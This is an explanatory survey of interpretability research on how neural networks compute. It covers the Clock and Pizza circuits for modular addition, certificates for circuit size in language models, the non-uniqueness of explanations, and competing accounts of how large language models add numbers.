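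A third kind of evidence is how well each formula fits the logits. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. That gap is informative, but a good fit by itself is weak evidence because the formulas overlap. In artificial examples in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the functions describing one algorithm explained 81% of the variance of the other.

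Zhong and colleagues also varied how much of the learned attention a network kept. Among networks with circular embeddings, those with little attention mostly had Pizza's scores and those with more had Clock's. The boundary was sharp and moved as the networks got wider. After several tries, they also obtained a very wide network with full attention that met their definition of Pizza, so the design didn't fully determine the outcome. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share fell to 6–12% with two to four layers. Most of the networks therefore solved the task but fitted neither description.

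### A Pizza network with Clock-like logits

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, examined how the neurons in constant-attention networks double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in a particular direction φ, and its effect on the logits has a phase of twice that angle. Adding up many neurons with evenly spread directions approximates an integral:

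∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn. Each neuron contributes roughly the area of one rectangle under the curve, and the sum has the doubled angle that Pizza requires.

The logits of the network they studied in most detail were a surprise. Although it had constant attention and followed Pizza's steps, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in most neurons, usually twice the main one. It adds a term proportional to

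−cos(k(a − b)) cos(k(a + b − c)).

For 8 + 2 with k = 30°, the first factor is −cos 180° = 1, so the extra term favours the right answer where the main Pizza term is zero. The companion circles provide the same correction. The extra term makes the logits depend less on a − b, and so makes them more like Clock's, without multiplication by attention. When Yip and colleagues isolated the part of the logits that comes from absolute values, Pizza's formula was again the better fit, by 99% to 85%. They found the doubled second frequency in about 84% of neurons across 151 networks trained from different random seeds.

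Zhong and colleagues define Pizza by the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| in the output, rather than by the exact circuit that produces it. Yip's network contains that factor in its main component, but other components largely hide it in the total, so someone who saw only the logits could easily mistake the network for a Clock.

### One abstract algorithm for all the networks

The discovery of two algorithms for one small task seemed to count against the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions whatever their design or starting weights. If the hypothesis is true, understanding one network helps to explain others; otherwise, researchers may have to study every model from scratch.

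McCracken and colleagues defend universality by describing the networks more abstractly. They base this description on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a calculation with a large modulus into calculations with smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4 and 3 and 4 share no factor, one can find 8 + 6 (mod 12) from the sum's remainders on division by 3 and by 4. Both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders is 2. Numbers that leave the same remainder form a coset, so the answer is the number that the two cosets share.

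The modulus 59 is prime and has no such factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the circles. The main circles in Zhong's Pizza network have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. At frequency 17, the neighbours on the circle are numbers that differ by 7, because 7 × 17 = 119, which is one more than two full turns of 59. At frequency 3 they differ by 20, and at frequency 44 by 4. Suppose that the answer is 14 and that each circle can narrow it down only to 14 and its two neighbours:

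| Frequency | Remaining candidates |
|---|---|
| 17 | 7, 14, 21 |
| 3 | 14, 34, 53 |
| 44 | 10, 14, 18 |

Only 14 is on all three lists. Real logits fall off gradually instead of cutting off after one neighbour, but the principle is the same.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus if the frequencies are random and each circle contributes a Clock-type logit. By their bound, five frequencies at modulus 59, or seven at modulus 590, give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other logit by at least a tenth of its own value. In networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies they counted grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

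They also trained transformers and simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers and many settings. The response of a first-layer neuron was almost always a wave in a plus a wave in b, and in most settings they could replace these neurons with the fitted waves without lowering accuracy. Because this replacement is an intervention, it is better evidence than a good fit alone. With modulus 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected if the networks were doing something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

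McCracken and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their definition of an approximate coset is broad enough that any neuron that responds as a wave will satisfy their theorem about cosets. So the experiments mainly establish that the neurons compute waves and that a few frequencies suffice. The abstract algorithm also doesn't specify how the network gets from a and b to a + b on each circle, which is the step where Clock and Pizza differ. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they allow that Clock and Pizza circuits could be very different implementations of the same template. Their argument puts both under one description but doesn't show that they are the same at a more detailed level.

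### The same disc in the published networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the two circuits are the same in practice. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's group published and examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons, before the ReLU. If a network has already added the angles at this point, pairs with the same sum should map to the same point, and the 3,481 pairs should form a circle. If it has only averaged the embeddings, the pairs should spread over a disc.

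Both networks produced a disc. In each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the examined group of neurons, which all had the same frequency. The supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which had been the distinguishing feature of Pizza.

Their theorem explains why a disc should appear. Write θ_a and θ_b for the angles of the two numbers, and suppose that the input to each neuron is

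cos(θ_a + φ_L) + cos(θ_b + φ_R),

where φ_L and φ_R are phases that differ from neuron to neuron. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, with common value φ, the input expands to

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θ_a + sin θ_b) sin φ.

Only the quantities in brackets depend on a and b, and they are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint. The neurons together carry only these two numbers, however many neurons there are, so the pairs lie on a disc. If the phases instead vary independently, the neurons carry cos θ_a, sin θ_a, cos θ_b and sin θ_b separately, and the pairs lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

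The theorem assumes that the phases for a and b have the same distribution and are not confined to a few fixed values. More importantly, it assumes that each neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. Clock requires products of the two at this stage, so this assumption already excludes it. The theorem is therefore evidence against Clock only if measurements show that real neurons have this form. Most of the evidence against Clock comes from those measurements, including McCracken's replacement test.

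To see how general the pattern is, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 one-layer networks of each of four designs. Two designs use attention, one constant and one learned. Of the two without attention, one adds the embeddings and the other places them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which should have a = b if the neuron's phases match. In both attention designs, these pairs clustered near a = b. The statistical distance between the distributions for these two designs was 0.03, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.17–0.29 between the side-by-side design and the others. They also used topology to count the holes in the shapes formed by the pairs, since a disc has none and a circle has one. The first layers of both attention designs mostly gave discs, while the side-by-side networks gave tori.

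The Clock account requires attention to do most of the multiplication in the standard networks, and these results make that unlikely. But the small difference between the two designs' distributions is statistically significant, and some neurons in the learned-attention networks contain a Clock-like term, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak source of non-linearity. Gradient symmetricity still separates the designs fairly well, with a distance of 0.77 between them, although it can't classify every network. The claim that all four designs share an algorithm also depends on treating a disc as a flattened torus and counting both as ways of getting from two circles to one.

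Later papers describe these networks in different terms. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* places Pizza-type neurons in the first layer of both attention designs and Clock-type interactions in later layers and in the logits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still reports distance irrelevance, and its networks' values of 0.976–0.990 are well within the range that Zhong's group assigned to Clock.

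### What has to match

Whether the two published networks use the same algorithm depends on which of their properties one compares.

| Property | Published Clock and Pizza networks |
|---|---|
| Answers to all 3,481 sums | Same |
| Combining several circles to narrow down the answer | Same |
| Shape of the inputs to the first layer of neurons | Same (disc) |
| Response to changes in each embedding (gradient symmetricity) | Different (0.33 and 0.99) |
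| Dependence of the correct logit on a − b (distance irrelevance) | Different (0.85 and 0.17) |

Marr's three levels don't resolve this, because every row after the first concerns how the network computes the function and would normally fall under his algorithmic level. The boundary between function and algorithm is also unclear. McCracken and colleagues suggest that their abstract algorithm belongs at Marr's top level, along with the function. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the trade-off formally. Many different circuits can fit the same high-level interpretation, and the more detail it leaves out, the more circuits will fit. An abstract enough description could make almost any two networks that solve a task count as the same, while a detailed enough one would separate two training runs that differ only in their frequencies.

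The choice of level matters because different levels support different predictions. Someone asking whether the standard network depends on multiplication by attention should look at the first-layer inputs, where both networks have a disc. Someone planning to shrink the networks by removing circles needs to know how their logits depend on a − b. With only one circle left, the Pizza network fails for certain values of a − b but the Clock network doesn't, even though the intact networks give the same answer to every sum.

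## Equal accuracy with different circuits

The dispute over Clock and Pizza is partly about which properties of two networks to compare. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the smallest number of components that carry the information the answer depends on. This number often differs between networks with equal or nearly equal accuracy. Since nobody can test a language model on every prompt, the paper also works out how many experiments are needed to establish the number.

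### Success rate and circuit size

An interchange intervention on a set S of components succeeds if the network then gives the answer that the donor's activations call for. The success rate μ_S is the probability of this over the pairs of inputs in the test. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold τ:

M_τ = min{|S| : μ_S > τ}.

Suppose the best single component succeeds on 40% of pairs, the best two on 85% and the best three on 93%. The circuit size is then 3 at a 90% threshold and 2 at an 80% threshold.

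Darade and Thorat's circuits had to work with all other links blocked, whereas here everything outside S still runs on the original input. A small circuit therefore means that the information distinguishing the two inputs passes through few components, which might not be able to do the task alone.

He and colleagues first trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry six numbers, called hidden units, from each step to the next. After each bit of a six-bit sequence, the network had to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd, a task called running parity. Every network got all 64 possible sequences right, so they all compute the same function on six-bit sequences.

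The swap takes place after the third bit. Suppose the original sequence starts with 110, the donor starts with 100, and both continue with 010. The original has three 1s, so its answer is "odd", and the donor has two, so its answer is "even". If the swapped units carry the parity of the first three bits, the network should answer "even" after the swap. He and colleagues calculated the success rate of all 64 subsets of the six units over all 512 combinations of original start, donor start and continuation. At a threshold of 0.90, the circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one. This threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because the two starts have the same parity in half of the combinations, so swapping nothing succeeds about half the time.

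### Six language models that identify the right name

The next experiment used six language models with the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which copy information between tokens. One is OpenAI's model, and researchers at Stanford trained the other five with the same recipe but different random seeds. In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". The donor prompt repeats "Mary" instead of "John", so its answer is "John". He and colleagues replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with those from the donor prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the donor's answer.

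For each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of heads.

| Model | Accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.90 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
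| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small differs from the Stanford models in how it scales attention as well as in its seed, so its extra head may not be due to chance. But the five Stanford models differ from each other only in the seed, and at a threshold of 0.95, three of them need two heads and the other two need three. These counts are sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 would increase the number of heads from two to three for seeds 49 and 343, and from three to four for GPT-2 small.

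### The minimum cost of a claim about a circuit

For larger models, researchers can only estimate success rates from a sample of prompts. He and colleagues therefore ask how many interventions it takes to be confident of a claim such as "some set of at most three heads succeeds more than 90% of the time". They define a certificate as a rule for when to stop testing and accept the claim. Testing may stop after any trial, and the probability of accepting a false claim must be at most α, whatever the true mechanism is.

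The cost depends on the information distance, D*. This is the average evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false, provided that the researcher divides the trials between possible experiments in the best way. A certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials on average.

Take a single set of heads with a true success rate of 0.95, a threshold of 0.90 and α = 0.05. The nearest mechanism that makes the claim false has a success rate of exactly 0.90. Each success is 0.95/0.90 = 1.056 times as likely under the true rate as under this alternative, while each failure is only 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 times as likely. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives

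D* = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) = 0.0167.

An error level of 0.05 requires odds of 20 to 1, and ln 20 is about 3.00, so the minimum is 3.00/0.0167, or about 180 interventions. If the true rate is 0.91, D* falls to 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. For a small gap Δ between the success rate and the threshold τ, D* is approximately Δ²/(2τ(1 − τ)), so halving the gap requires about four times as many interventions.

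Seeds 81 and 343 of the Stanford models both have a circuit size of 2 at a threshold of 0.90, and He and colleagues tested the same number of candidate sets in each. Certifying that two heads suffice took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, but 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair succeeds 90.5% of the time, just above the threshold.

If D* is zero, no amount of data will distinguish the two systems. He and colleagues constructed a recurrent network and a chain without feedback whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities two steps after the input. Someone who can only set the input and read the output at that step can never tell which one they have. Reading one unit inside the system gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct one after about 17 trials.

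### Why ruling out smaller circuits costs more

To show that some set of at most three heads suffices, a researcher needs only one set that works, so the minimum number of trials is the number needed for the working set that takes the fewest to confirm. To show that no smaller set suffices, they have to rule out every head on its own and every pair. Trials on one pair give no evidence about another, so the minimum is the sum of the trials needed to rule out each of these sets.

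He et al. measured circuit sizes in Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, on prompts such as "The capital of France is". The donor prompt named a different country. Three models in the family answered with at least 99.9% accuracy, but their circuit sizes at a threshold of 0.90 differed.

| Parameters | Circuit size | Interventions to show that this many heads suffice | To rule out every single head | To rule out every pair |
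|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 132 | 800 | not needed |
| 3 billion | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

The smallest of these models has 336 heads, which form 56,280 pairs. Most pairs never succeed. A pair with a success rate of at least 0.90 would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures are enough to rule a pair out. Two trials per pair come to 112,560, close to the actual total.

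If the error rate for each pair is 5%, the chance of wrongly concluding that no pair suffices is also at most 5%, however many pairs there are. That conclusion is false only if some pair does reach the threshold, and the audit can lead to it only by wrongly ruling out that pair, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

Finding a set that works can also require a huge search, since the largest class that He and colleagues considered contained about 10²⁶ sets. Their certificate counts evidence about a set only after the search proposes it. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on how early the search proposes a good set, and hardly at all on how many sets exist.

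### Plain estimates and registered audits

Researchers more often test every candidate set on one batch of prompts and infer the circuit size from the results. He and colleagues tested the reliability of this method by setting thresholds half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so any claim that a set exceeded the threshold was false. The plain estimate still supported the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. At a success rate near 90%, the standard error is 3 points with 100 prompts and about 0.7 points with 2,000, both larger than the half-point gap. Taking the best result from hundreds of sets makes false claims even more likely. The certificates supported none of the false claims in 3,600 audits of the six models.

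An error of half a point in a success rate may not matter much by itself, but it matters when a researcher reports only the circuit size, because it can change that size from 3 to 2. Ordinary samples are more reliable when the success rate is further from the threshold. In a recurrent network whose best set was two points below the threshold, the plain estimate was wrong 39% of the time with 100 trials per set but only 2% of the time with 1,000.

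He and colleagues then audited seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They wrote down each claim, its candidate sets and its predicted cost before running the interventions to test it. They certified 220 of the 223 audited claims that a certain number of heads suffices, and for 89% of these the cost was within the predicted range. All three failures were at a threshold of 0.98 in the smallest model, where the most frequently tested sets succeeded on 98.0–98.1% of trials. Every certified set also exceeded its threshold on separate samples of prompts.

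The result of 220 out of 223 is little guide to how often claims about mechanisms are true in general, because a pilot study had already selected claims that were likely to hold. The search and pilot together used about 8 million interventions, compared with 335,000 for the certificates. Certifying an exact circuit size was harder than certifying an upper limit. At a threshold of 0.90, He and colleagues certified an exact size in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. For the largest model, on the task of identifying the right name, they could only narrow the size to between 2 and 7.

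### Whether a different count means a different algorithm

Two networks can have different circuit sizes and still use the same algorithm. Suppose a network records parity as a total of +1 for odd and −1 for even, and later steps use only the sign of the total. If one unit holds the whole total, swapping that unit flips the sign, so the circuit size is 1. If three units hold a third each, swapping one changes the total from +1 to +⅓, which has the same sign, and swapping a second changes it to −⅓. The circuit size is then 2, although the calculation has the same steps.

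Something like this probably explains some of the differences between the language models. During the second half of training, the circuit size of seed 21 at a threshold of 0.95 went from 2 to 3 and back to 2, while the success rate of its best pair fell from 95.8% to 93.7% and then rose to 96.3%. These changes seem too small to conclude that the model changed its algorithm twice.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues described for this task in 2022 gives some idea of what the heads in GPT-2 small do. In their account, S-inhibition heads pass on which name the sentence has repeated, so that later heads, called name movers, copy the other name. All three heads in GPT-2 small's smallest set are S-inhibition heads. Since they do the same job, their number depends more on how the model splits that job among heads than on which steps it carries out.

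The Stanford models might divide the task among their heads differently from GPT-2 small. Each Stanford pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, whereas GPT-2 small's three heads are in layers 7 and 8 and its name movers are in layers 9 and 10. The Stanford pairs may therefore combine an S-inhibition head with a name mover, but a head's layer is not enough to determine its function. The five models could also use different algorithms from one another, even though they all need two heads at a threshold of 0.90.

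He and colleagues show that equally accurate models pass the relevant information through different numbers of heads in different places. Anyone who wants to monitor or edit those heads has to find them separately in each model, even if the models turn out to use the same algorithm.

### How the choice of ablation affects the result

The donor prompts in the name task differ from the originals in only one word, so the swapped heads only have to carry information about which name is repeated. The rest of the model still supplies everything the two prompts share, including the fact that the next word should be a name. This helps explain why three heads are enough in GPT-2 small even though Wang's circuit includes at least eleven.

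Researchers who test a circuit by ablating (removing) the rest of the model usually report its faithfulness, meaning how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this score can change a great deal with seemingly minor details of the ablation. Suppose the task is to predict a name, and a researcher replaces the outputs of the attention heads outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts. These averages may still indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to supply the right name. If the researcher sets the outputs to zero instead, the circuit also has to indicate that a name comes next, so the same circuit could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

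Miller and colleagues conclude that faithfulness scores depend on researchers' choices as well as on the circuit, and they reasonably ask for clearer statements of what a circuit is supposed to do. A claim that specifies the ablation and the donor prompts can be definite, but it is narrower than the claim that a circuit "performs the task".

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for every explanation of some very small networks. Their main example computes XOR, a function of two bits that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". When both bits are 1, the first method's intermediate results, "A or B" and "A and B", are both 1, while the second method's are both 0.

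The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each neuron as a logic gate and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. In a separate search, they started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that could represent the algorithms' intermediate results. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

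One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when input bits A and B are both 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If a researcher counts every value above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B", but with a cut-off of 1.5 it computes "A and B". The network's inputs have only four basic combinations, so there is little data to rule out either interpretation.

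When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. The last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

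Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Anyone who does need one, they suggest, could require an explanation to account for every component it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and they acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks.

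The results from He and colleagues support the idea that whether a circuit is unique depends partly on the question asked. In each of the five Stanford models, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads exceeded the threshold of 0.90. The smallest set of heads that carried the answer was therefore unique under that test, but this does not show what the two heads compute.

### Mappings that do the computing themselves

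To test a whole algorithm with interchange interventions, researchers need a mapping that specifies which activations represent which intermediate quantities. In causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network if, under some mapping, changing a quantity in the algorithm and changing the matching activations in the network always lead to the same output. The definition doesn't require the mapping to be linear, but researchers usually allow only linear mappings, which in practice rotate the activations and pick out some of the resulting coordinates.

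In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task describes any network that solves it. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart, that each layer has, for every possible output, some activation that can produce it, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

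Roughly speaking, a sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input from the activations and compute whatever quantity the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can then choose activations that make the network produce the required answer. Because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm's computation, the match provides no evidence about how the network computes its answers.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this experimentally in Pythia language models of four sizes. They tested an algorithm for the same kind of name task. The algorithm first records which of the two names the sentence repeats, then outputs the other. With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random, untrained weights matched the algorithm on 100% of held-out interventions, although they couldn't do the task. In the largest model, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only after training.

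Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that a perfect mapping exists, which amounts to extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The held-out results weaken this caveat, at least for simple tasks with similar prompts. But flexible mappings don't always succeed in practice. In another task, the match with one algorithm stayed at around 50% whichever kind of mapping they used.

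Allowing only linear mappings avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which they don't always do. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be. Fitting the same kind of mapping to an untrained network, as Darade and Thorat did with probes, is a useful check. If the untrained network matches the algorithm just as well, the match is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

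He and colleagues avoid this problem by swapping the outputs of whole heads without a learned mapping. They note that their certificates would also work for information found with learned mappings, but then the problem would return. A certificate could correctly guarantee that swaps in an untrained network succeed more than 90% of the time, even though the algorithm attributed to the network existed only in the mapping.

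### Adding mechanism tests to an evaluation

Despite these difficulties, some researchers want to report tests of mechanism alongside accuracy. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried this in *Beyond Accuracy* on two small language models that turn English requests into database queries. The requests use synonyms for the table and column names listed in the database's schema. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should produce a query for the column "website" in the table "backup". One model received the schema with every training example, while the other never received one and had to learn which names usually go with which words.

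The models got 99.1% and 93.5% of table and column names right when tested under the conditions they were trained in. Habibi and colleagues then changed one word of the schema in 100 prompts and applied three criteria. First, the change had to shift the model's preference between two answers by a minimum amount. Second, restoring the original activation at that word in a single layer had to undo at least 90% of the shift. Third, the layer where this restoration worked most often across the prompts had to be one of the layers where it worked for the prompt being tested. The model trained with schemas met all three criteria on 76% of prompts and the other model on 59%, a gap of 17 points compared with 5.6 points in accuracy.

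The comparison looks weaker under a stricter measure of accuracy, because the models produced exactly the right query 94.0% and 72.1% of the time, a gap of 22 points. The rules may also be too easy to satisfy, since a model that had never seen a schema in training passed on 59% of prompts. The two versions of each prompt differ in only one word, so restoring the activation at that word in an early layer almost turns one prompt back into the other. This should undo most of the shift in any model that reacts to the word at all. Layers 0 to 2 did account for 89% of the passes by the model trained with schemas.

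Habibi and colleagues present the work as a position paper and say that the thresholds need calibrating on tasks where the true mechanism is known. They found a gap of 10 to 20 points with other thresholds, so the result does not depend on one setting. But removing the schema showed more clearly which model relied on it. Without a schema, the model trained with schemas produced no exactly correct queries and got only 40.4% of the names right, although the unfamiliar prompt format may account for part of the drop.

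## How large language models add numbers

Most of the networks described so far learned one narrow task from data made for it. Large language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and their developers don't choose the method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that such models use a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many simple rules, rather than a general procedure or memorised sums. In their account, each rule makes some answers more likely, and together the rules usually favour the right one.

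The models tested were GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023) and two sizes of Llama 3 (2024). Each prompt was a problem such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer short enough to fit in one token. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
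| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

The answers to half of the division problems round down to 0, which inflates the scores of the two older models, GPT-J and Pythia. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the mechanism only in problems that a model got right, so their account covers fewer than half of the addition problems for these two models.

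### Finding and sorting the neurons

Researchers found the circuit in Llama 3 8B by replacing the activations of one component at a time with those from an unrelated problem and measuring how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. Few attention heads mattered. Three of them copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final token, where neurons in the later layers do most of the remaining computation. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at that token, from layer 16 onwards.

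The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96. This measure is based on the right answer's score as a share of the highest score, not on how many problems the circuit got right. If the right answer scores 24 and a wrong one scores 25, the share is 0.96, but the model gets the problem wrong.

About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found that many responded to recognisable patterns. Range neurons respond when one of the numbers, or the answer, lies in some interval. One was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Modulo neurons respond to a particular remainder, and pattern neurons to particular digits in particular places. Other neurons respond to problems with two equal numbers or to small sets of division answers.

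A program then matched neurons to rules. If a rule applied to 1,000 prompts, the program took the 1,000 prompts that activated the neuron most and counted a match if the rule applied to at least 60% of them. 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule. The strength of this evidence depends on the rule. "The first number is even" applies to half of all prompts, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with it by about 50%. Only about 9% of the subtraction problems have answers from 150 to 180, so a 60% overlap with that rule is much less likely to happen by chance.

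### How several rules single out one answer

Take 47 + 38 again, and suppose that three neurons respond to it. One favours answers from 70 to 100, another favours answers that end in 5, and the last favours answers that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 4. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons of all these kinds, although this combination is only an illustration. If each neuron adds one point to every answer it favours, the scores are:

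| Answer | From 70 to 100 | Ends in 5 | Remainder 1 (mod 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 81 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 84 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 105 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers that satisfy both remainder rules are 20 apart (5, 25, 45, 65, 85, 105 and so on), and only 85 is in the range. No single neuron has to identify 85, and the model can lose one neuron and still somewhat favor the right answer.

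The rules leave some of the arithmetic unexplained. A neuron that responds to answers between 70 and 100 must already depend on both numbers, perhaps through a weighted sum of their sizes, which is itself a rough addition. Nikankin and colleagues show what these neurons respond to, but not how the neurons compute their responses.

### Testing the rules by ablation

Researchers tested this account by setting all the neurons for one rule to zero, then comparing 100 prompts to which the rule applied with 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on the prompts where the rule applied, a larger drop than on the others. A partial drop fits the account, because other rules still favour the right answer.

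Next, for each prompt, they removed the neurons whose rules matched its numbers and correct answer. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so the heuristics don't seem to have replaced an earlier method.

These results are good evidence that the model uses these neurons to output the answer, but weaker evidence of how it reaches that answer, because the procedure selects many of the neurons for raising the correct answer's score. If earlier layers had already computed 85 by a general method and these neurons only converted the result into an output, removing the ones that favour 85 would do similar damage. The probe's failure before layer 16 is evidence against this, though a linear probe can miss information stored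 in another form.

The model's mistakes loosely fit the account. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems the model answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost.

### Rules or waves

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark give a different account of how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (2024) add. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. One coordinate grows with the number's size, and others place it on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argue that the models add by combining the angles on these circles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

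This may partly be another description of the same neurons. For the answer 85, circles with periods of 10 and 100 would give a candidate s the score

cos(2π(s − 85)/10) + cos(2π(s − 85)/100).

The first wave peaks at every number that ends in 5, so a neuron that follows it would look like a pattern neuron. The second wave is high near 85 and falls off slowly, so over a limited span it resembles a range rule. The two waves add up to 2 at 85 and to 1.81 at both 84 and 95. They add up to 2 again at 185, so the model also needs the size coordinate to distinguish 185 from 85.

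Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as only part of a more varied mechanism, because they found many kinds of rule across four operations. The trigonometric account is more specific about how the two numbers combine, which their rules don't explain. If it is correct, rotating the activations on one of the circles should shift the answer by a matching amount, which a set of unrelated rules would give no reason to expect.

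### Claude 3.5 Haiku's method and its explanation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, followed the links between its features, and checked some of those links by intervening on the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and combining the two results gives 95.

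This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to 88–97 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. The method has no separate step for carrying, so the estimate must account for the carry by being precise enough to distinguish 95 from 85.

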